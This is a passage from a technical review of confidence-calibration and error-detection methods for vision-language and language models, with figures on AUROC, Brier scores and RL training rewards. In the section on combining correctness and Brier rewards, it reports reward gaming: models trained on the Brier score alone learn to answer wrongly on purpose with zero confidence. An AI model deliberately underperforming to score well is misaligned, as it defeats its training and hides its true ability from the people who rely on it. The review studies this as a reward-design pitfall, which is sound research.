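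A detector with an AUROC above 0.8 can therefore miss half the errors while flagging a tenth of the right answers. The figures also bound FPR@95, the share of wrong answers accepted when 95% of right answers are accepted. That threshold flags 5% of right answers, which lies between the two columns, so UMPIRE's FPR@95 must be between 48.6% and 80.4% on average.

This table omits verbal confidence, which elsewhere in the paper had an average AUROC of 0.535 for LLaVA-1.5-13B on three sets of image questions. UMPIRE reached 0.772 on the same questions with only two samples. A score at chance level would catch about 1% of errors at one setting and 10% at the other. A clustered score could catch none if more than 10% of the right answers share the lowest confidence the model gives. But LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and newer ones may state their confidence more usefully, as GPT-5 did in the radiology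 cases.

### Reversing the question

Repeating a question cannot reveal that a model gives the same answer regardless of the input. *FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) looks for such answers by changing the input in two ways. Equivalent changes, such as turning the picture grey, blurring it slightly or rewording the question, should not change the answer. Complementary changes, such as asking whether the cat is behind the car instead of in front of it, should reverse the answer.

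The uncertainty score is

−ln(share of answers that stay the same after equivalent changes) − ln(share that change after complementary ones)

Suppose a model keeps its answer in seven of eight equivalent versions but changes it in only two of eight complementary versions. The first term is 0.13 and the second is 1.39, which total 1.52. Under ordinary sampling, the model would have looked consistent, but the second term shows that it barely responds to the question. With eight versions of each kind, the score can take 31 different values, so ties are still possible but less of a problem than with agreement alone.

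Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five open-weight models on questions about where objects are in a picture. FESTA had an average AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset and 0.88 on another, compared with 0.58 and 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.68 and 0.58 for the entropy of repeated answers. On questions about the order, length and number of sounds, FESTA averaged between 0.77 and 0.89 for two audio models and a third system that passed audio descriptions to a text model.

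The image datasets were small, with 143 and 100 questions. Qwen-2.5-VL answered 95% of the 100 correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 on that dataset depends on only about five mistakes. The method also suits these questions unusually well, because a phrase like "in front of" has an obvious opposite. For a question like "Which bird is this?", someone has to work out a change that should produce a different answer. Even for the tasks they tested, Bhattacharya and colleagues needed some human supervision to produce the altered inputs.

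### Hiding the evidence

A simpler change is to hide the part of the image that the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, uses an object detector to find that part, blurs it, and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is a token's probability with the clear image, *q* is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all tokens. If a model gives yes 0.90 and no 0.10 before the blur, and 0.88 and 0.12 after it, the result is 0.002. If the blur leaves it undecided at 0.50 each, the result is 0.37. Zhang counts anything below 0.05 as insensitive.

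Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions fell below this threshold. The information about the blur had reached the model. On 83 such questions, a simple classifier using the output of each model's image encoder could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the model's most probable token on only 2% to 11% of the questions.

Zhang takes this as evidence that models often fail to use what they see. That is one explanation, but a model can detect a blur and still have the evidence it needs to answer, since a blurred elephant is still recognizable. A model may also be able to infer the object from the rest of the scene. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, in a test with one model, only about 6% of questions were insensitive. The 40% to 97% range is better read as an upper limit on how often models ignore the relevant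 part of the image.

Visual insensitivity is inconsistent at detecting mistakes. It did best with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice questions with the whole image blurred, where its AUROC was 0.85 for mathematics and 0.87 for science, but those categories had only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.29, meaning that answers that ignored the image were more often right. Across 18 model-benchmark pairs, the best signal was the highest token probability in ten, a mixture that included visual insensitivity in seven, and visual insensitivity alone in one.

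Insensitivity may be more useful for breaking ties than these figures suggest. On a benchmark about whether objects are present, it had almost no correlation with stated confidence (between −0.08 and +0.05), so it can separate answers that share a confidence score of 95. Whether this helps depends on the model and the task, and a developer would need labelled examples to find out.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues train a probe, blind-image contrastive ranking, partly on blacked-out images. It learns this relationship from labelled examples instead of assuming it. Black images worked better in training than white images, random noise, or blurred or pixel-shuffled copies. The training penalty excludes wrong answers because there is no reason to expect the real image to raise confidence in them.

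The extra training broadened the probe's range of scores. Of the answers it scored between 0.8 and 1.0, 91.3% were right, compared with 42.1% of those it scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The probe was also more accurate than the other methods in the case it was designed for, questions where the model behaved as if the image made no difference.

### Adding an image signal to recalibration

Byun and colleagues tested recalibration and image signals on questions about medical scans. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. AUROC did not change, because Platt scaling converted the scores with a strictly increasing curve.

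They then added a hallucination score, which estimates whether an answer is based on the image. Methods of this kind compare the model's outputs for the original image with those for an altered one. Two answers with a stated confidence of 95 can now get different scores if one seems less connected to the image.

Byun and colleagues found that this addition improved calibration and raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight models. The gain was largest for stated confidence on open questions, at 10.1 points. InternVL3-8B, for example, rose from 0.614 to 0.742. The hallucination score helped less on closed questions, and for LLaVA-NeXT-7B the AUROC of stated confidence fell slightly, from 0.558 to 0.547. For developers who can access the model's raw scores, the gap between those for "yes" and "no" was a more useful extra signal on closed questions.

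This is good evidence that the extra signal carries information, since added noise could not have raised AUROC. However, AUROC was low to begin with, and at 0.742 a wrong answer still ranks above a right one about a quarter of the time.

### What the methods cost

| Method | What the program must read | Extra work for each question | Labelled examples for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with or without stated confidence | Text | About 5 to 20 replies | No |
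| UMPIRE | Token probabilities and activations | About 5 replies | No |
| FESTA | Text | About 16 altered inputs | No |
| Visual insensitivity | Next-token probabilities | One run on a blurred image, and finding the region to blur | No |
| Blind-image ranking | Activations | Almost none | Yes |
| Hallucination-aware calibration | Confidence and a hallucination score | Runs on altered images | Yes |

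Any of these scores needs some labelled examples if the developer wants to choose a threshold for a particular error rate.

Repeated sampling takes the most time and tokens with reasoning models. In the radiology test, one reply from GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average and about 6,300 tokens. Twenty replies per case took 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens, compared with 178,000 tokens for Gemini-3-Pro. Running the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the bill. Han and colleagues found that about ten replies were enough for stable results.

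Repeated sampling takes much less time when the answers are short and the model is small. Lau and colleagues measured 1.04 seconds per question for UMPIRE with five samples on one graphics processor, compared with 0.43 seconds for an answer with a stated confidence. Using 50 samples instead of five took eight times as long and raised AUROC only from 0.867 to 0.876. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 16 altered inputs were enough for FESTA, although they tried up to 112.

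### Errors that survive every repetition

More samples don't help with a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the radiology cases was 74.5% with its first reply and 72.3% with a majority vote over 20 replies. The drop could be due to chance, but Han and colleagues suggest that voting corrected little because the model's errors were consistent. The combined score can flag such an error only if the model states a lower confidence. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that UMPIRE misses a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability, because both terms of the UMPIRE score are then low.

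Altering images and questions can catch the errors in which the model ignores the picture or the wording. It is less effective when the model looks at the right thing and misreads it. Suppose a model mistakes an unlisted bird for a lorikeet because the two have similar feathers. Its answer would stay the same under a little noise, disappear when the image is blacked out, and reverse correctly when the question is reversed. The wrong answer would therefore pass all these tests. A detector of unfamiliar images has to handle such lookalikes, and none of these studies tested that task.

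A second model may not make the same mistake. Ding and colleagues replaced six of Qwen2.5-VL's ten sampled answers with answers from the other two models, and the match between confidence and correctness on Visual7W rose from 57.0% to 63.2%. The benefit depends on the models having different weaknesses, but models may share some of them. Zhang found that models tended to be insensitive to the image on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, even though most of them had different image encoders.

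## Training models to state graded confidence

Generating repeated answers or altering images adds computation to every question. A developer with an open-weight model can instead train it once to give a more informative confidence score in a single reply. Much of this training rewards the model for a low Brier score, a measure devised in 1950 to check weather forecasts.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of an answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence *c*, written as a probability, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0025 on a right answer and 0.9025 on a wrong one.

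If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model states confidence *c* in an answer that has probability *p* of being correct, and training penalizes it by (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being correct. When *p* is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 0.95 gives 0.2725. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *c* and *y*, the same model would do best by stating 1.

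Over many answers, the average Brier score splits into three parts. For each stated value *c*, let *w* be the share of answers with that value and *a* their accuracy, and let *A* be the accuracy over all answers. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*(*c* − *a*)² − Σ *w*(*a* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*)

The Brier score can be split into three parts. The first is squared calibration error. The second is separation, which is large when answers with different stated confidence values differ in accuracy. Forecasters call this resolution, but it isn't the number of distinct values. The third is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right.

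Suppose three models each get 700 of 1,000 answers right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Separation | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 every time | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 on 500 answers (450 right), 0.50 on the rest (250 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Training aimed only at low calibration error could stop at the second model, whose confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The Brier score also rewards separation, but in this example it improves more when the cluster moves from 0.95 to 0.70 than when the model learns to tell the two halves apart. Even the third model has an FPR@95 of 100%, because 250 of its 700 right answers share its lowest confidence score.

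*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found this gap between calibration and separation in practice. Stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers had similar calibration errors (0.036 and 0.043), but the separation term was more than twice as large for agreement, though the two signals covered partly different questions. Training can produce the same gap. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a model trained on few labelled examples had a low calibration error but a poor AUROC, apparently because it had learned little more than its own average accuracy.

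### Rewarding right answers and honest numbers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds the Brier score to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its method, RLCR, gives each reply a reward of *y* − (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

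Training needs a reward for correctness because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score alone, and the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. Doubling the weight of the Brier score is also risky. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly and states that confidence, its expected reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero. On one set, accuracy on hard questions was 9.6% with this reward and 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone.

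Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make some answers uncertain. RLCR produced a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 when training rewarded only correctness, and accuracy was almost the same. After training on mathematics, RLCR's AUROC was 0.67, well below the 0.78 of a separate classifier trained to detect the model's mistakes.

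### Why the numbers stay clustered

A model trained this way can become better calibrated while still using only a few confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open-weight models gave fewer than 5% of their replies a confidence below 0.5 before any such training. They then trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Calibration error fell during training, but the number of distinct values stayed low and AUROC did not rise.

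RLCR did better in the final tests, where its average AUROC on mathematics was 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the untrained model. But its confidence still changed little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from the numbers it tries, and the push towards or away from each number is proportional to the probability of writing it. If a model writes 60 once in a thousand replies, the push towards 60 is tiny, even when 60 would be the best number.

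The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reward stage. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for a reply is the average of the success rate on that question and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, a right reply gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. About 61% of the targets are 0 or 1, so CalibSFT draws equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the chosen replies, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

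The table shows three of the five reward methods tested, with and without this first stage. All training was on mathematics, and all figures are percentages.

| Reward method | Mathematics: AUROC / ECE | With CalibSFT | Other subjects: AUROC / ECE | With CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 82.36 / 14.46 | 86.32 / 8.59 | 69.38 / 31.17 | 71.31 / 18.20 |
| DCPO | 78.21 / 12.16 | 85.08 / 10.39 | 68.13 / 32.41 | 72.75 / 17.31 |
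| C3RL | 68.36 / 28.06 | 79.70 / 14.35 | 62.19 / 48.00 | 63.03 / 17.38 |

On a hard mathematics test, the first stage also flattened the peaks in the distribution of stated values. A very fine scale wasn't necessary, since RLCR with CalibSFT had an AUROC of 86.05% when the model could choose from 21 values and 86.32% when it could choose from 101.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) directly rewards variety in confidence scores. After RLCR training, Qwen2.5-7B gave only scores with one decimal place, such as 0.8 and 0.9. The paper's method, CARE, pools 384 answers to different questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. It rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a right answer earns 0.04 at a confidence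 of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3. Two further rewards favour scores and parts of the scale that few other answers in the pool use. The trained model still often gave round numbers but also used many others.

The main test was coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of answers a system can accept while at most 5% of those are wrong. Unlike FPR@95, this measure falls to zero when too many answers at the highest score are wrong. If 8% of them are wrong, for example, no threshold meets the limit. On three sets of mathematics problems, average coverage was 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with CARE, at the same accuracy.

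Without the threshold reward, variety alone gave much lower coverage, at 16.3%, and the average error rate across all levels of coverage was 19.3%, the same as with RLCR. The full method lowered that average to 12.5%. Results were also weaker for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, whose coverage on mathematics was only 0.7% at 5% risk but 37.7% at 10% risk.

### Training signals for images

A program can check whether an answer is right, but usually not whether the model saw the picture correctly. *VL-Calibration*, which has the model rate its reading of the image and its reasoning separately, therefore needs a substitute label for the first rating. It builds one from two measurements of the model's description of the image:

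- how much the token probabilities change when the program hides 80% of the image;
- how spread out those probabilities are with the full image (their entropy).

The visual score is ln(change) − ln(entropy). A description with a change of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.25 scores 0.69, while one with 0.1 and 0.5 scores −1.61. The program compares each score with the others in the same training batch and converts it to a visual target between 0 and 1. The reward penalises the squared gap between this target and the visual rating, and the squared gap between the combined confidence and the correctness of the answer. Because the target is relative to the batch, it spreads over the scale even if all the images are easy. This should discourage clustering, but it also means the target is not the probability that the model saw the image correctly.

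Two ratings also allow more distinct scores than one. If both use whole numbers from 0 to 10, their harmonic mean can take 54 values. But if a model writes only 8, 9 or 10 for each rating, the mean can take only six values.

The training used 12,000 questions, and the tests covered 13 sets of image questions. For Qwen3-VL-4B, average AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763 and calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.098. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.694 and a calibration error of 0.167. Asking for separate ratings of visual confidence and confidence in the reasoning did not improve AUROC by itself, as RLCR with two ratings reached 0.682. Adding the visual score raised it to 0.751, and a heavier penalty on poorly grounded words in wrong replies raised it to 0.763. After training, the two ratings often differed. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, confidence in the reasoning ranged from 0.1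 to 1.0.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, create uncertainty by adding noise to part of an image. Their program finds the object a question is about, outlines it and adds noise only to that region. Before adding the noise, it picks a confidence label between 0% and 100%, which sets the amount. A label of 100% means no noise, and a label of 40% means 60% of the maximum number of noise steps. The model learns to state the label when asked how certain an answer is. A second stage trains it to prefer the label *c* to its opposite, 100 − *c*.

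This gives the model examples across the whole scale, but the labels are not measured probabilities. A model might recognise an elephant almost every time at the noise level labelled 60%. The second stage also teaches little near the middle of the scale, and at 50% the preferred and rejected numbers are the same.

The results are mixed. On the hardest version of POPE, a test of whether objects are present, calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2-8B but was still 0.395 for Qwen2-VL-7B, down from 0.477. On questions about the attributes of objects, Qwen-VL-Chat's Brier score improved from 0.473 to 0.278, still slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always stating 50%. AUROC rose for all four models on those questions, so the stated numbers became more informative. Adding noise to the whole image did not help, which supports targeting the object.

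### A planned failure and an unplanned success

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply how reliable ten repeated answers would show it to be. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the procedure and the criteria for success before collecting the results.

Before training, Gemma stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its internal activations reached 0.837. To build the training set, the model answered 2,000 other questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

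Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, AUROC had fallen to 0.509, accuracy had dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, and 98.4% of answers had near-maximum confidence. The outcome under the preregistered rules was "Stop".

Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained the model again on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control with the same answers but shuffled confidence targets, so the gain came from matching the targets to the questions. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, about as low as in the planned version.

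The new confidence was almost entirely two-valued:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The training targets explain the clustering, since the model had answered 85% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. These figures imply that about 22% of the right answers have a stated confidence of 5%, so FPR@95 is 100%. The training improved discrimination but did not fix the threshold.

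Cacioli compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten repeated answers, and concludes that one reply recovers about 77.5% of the signal. This comparison is misleading because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, which requires the answer key. A working system can only count how many agree. Chance performance is also an AUROC of 0.5, not 0, so one reply recovers about 55% of the signal above chance.

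An unplanned success is weaker evidence than a planned one because a researcher who has seen a failure can choose among many changes. One of them may work by luck or suit the particular test questions, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for that choice. Cacioli also used the same 1,000 test questions for both versions. The result is still plausible because there was a clear reason for the change, the effect was large and the control supports it. But it comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli calls for a new pre-registered test.

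The transfer results need even more caution. On 498 questions from MMLU, which the training did not include, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much from two thousand trivia questions. The training changed the format of its replies, and Cacioli used a different program to read each version's answers. The control can't show what caused the gain in accuracy, because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable.

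### Unfamiliar images and tasks

In most of these experiments, "out-of-distribution" means questions from a different dataset, not images outside a list of classes. Some of the gains carry over to such questions. Damani and colleagues' model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.68 on six sets of questions unlike its training data, almost as high as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The version trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.60 on other subjects. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* applied the same reward to Llama-3.2-3B and reported an AUROC of 0.664 on one medical test and 0.502 on a harder one, where the model answered 13% of the questions correctly.

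For images, *VL-Calibration* helped on several kinds of questions. On MMMU-Pro, the test of academic subjects, it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's AUROC from 0.610 to 0.735, although calibration error remained high at 0.335. The closest test to a truly abnormal input removed the pictures from a set of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average confidence with the picture | Average confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
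| None | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| *VL-Calibration* | 0.834 | 0.218 |

A missing picture is easier to notice than an unlisted bird that resembles a listed one. Averages also don't show how many scores overlap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested only questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, leaving medical and scientific images to later work.

None of these studies reports FPR@95. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's coverage figures come closest, but they concern wrong answers to text questions. The Brier score would work for unfamiliar images if *y* recorded whether an image belonged to the list instead of whether an answer was right. A developer would need to train on one kind of unfamiliar image and test on another, since a model could learn to recognise only the kind it had already seen.
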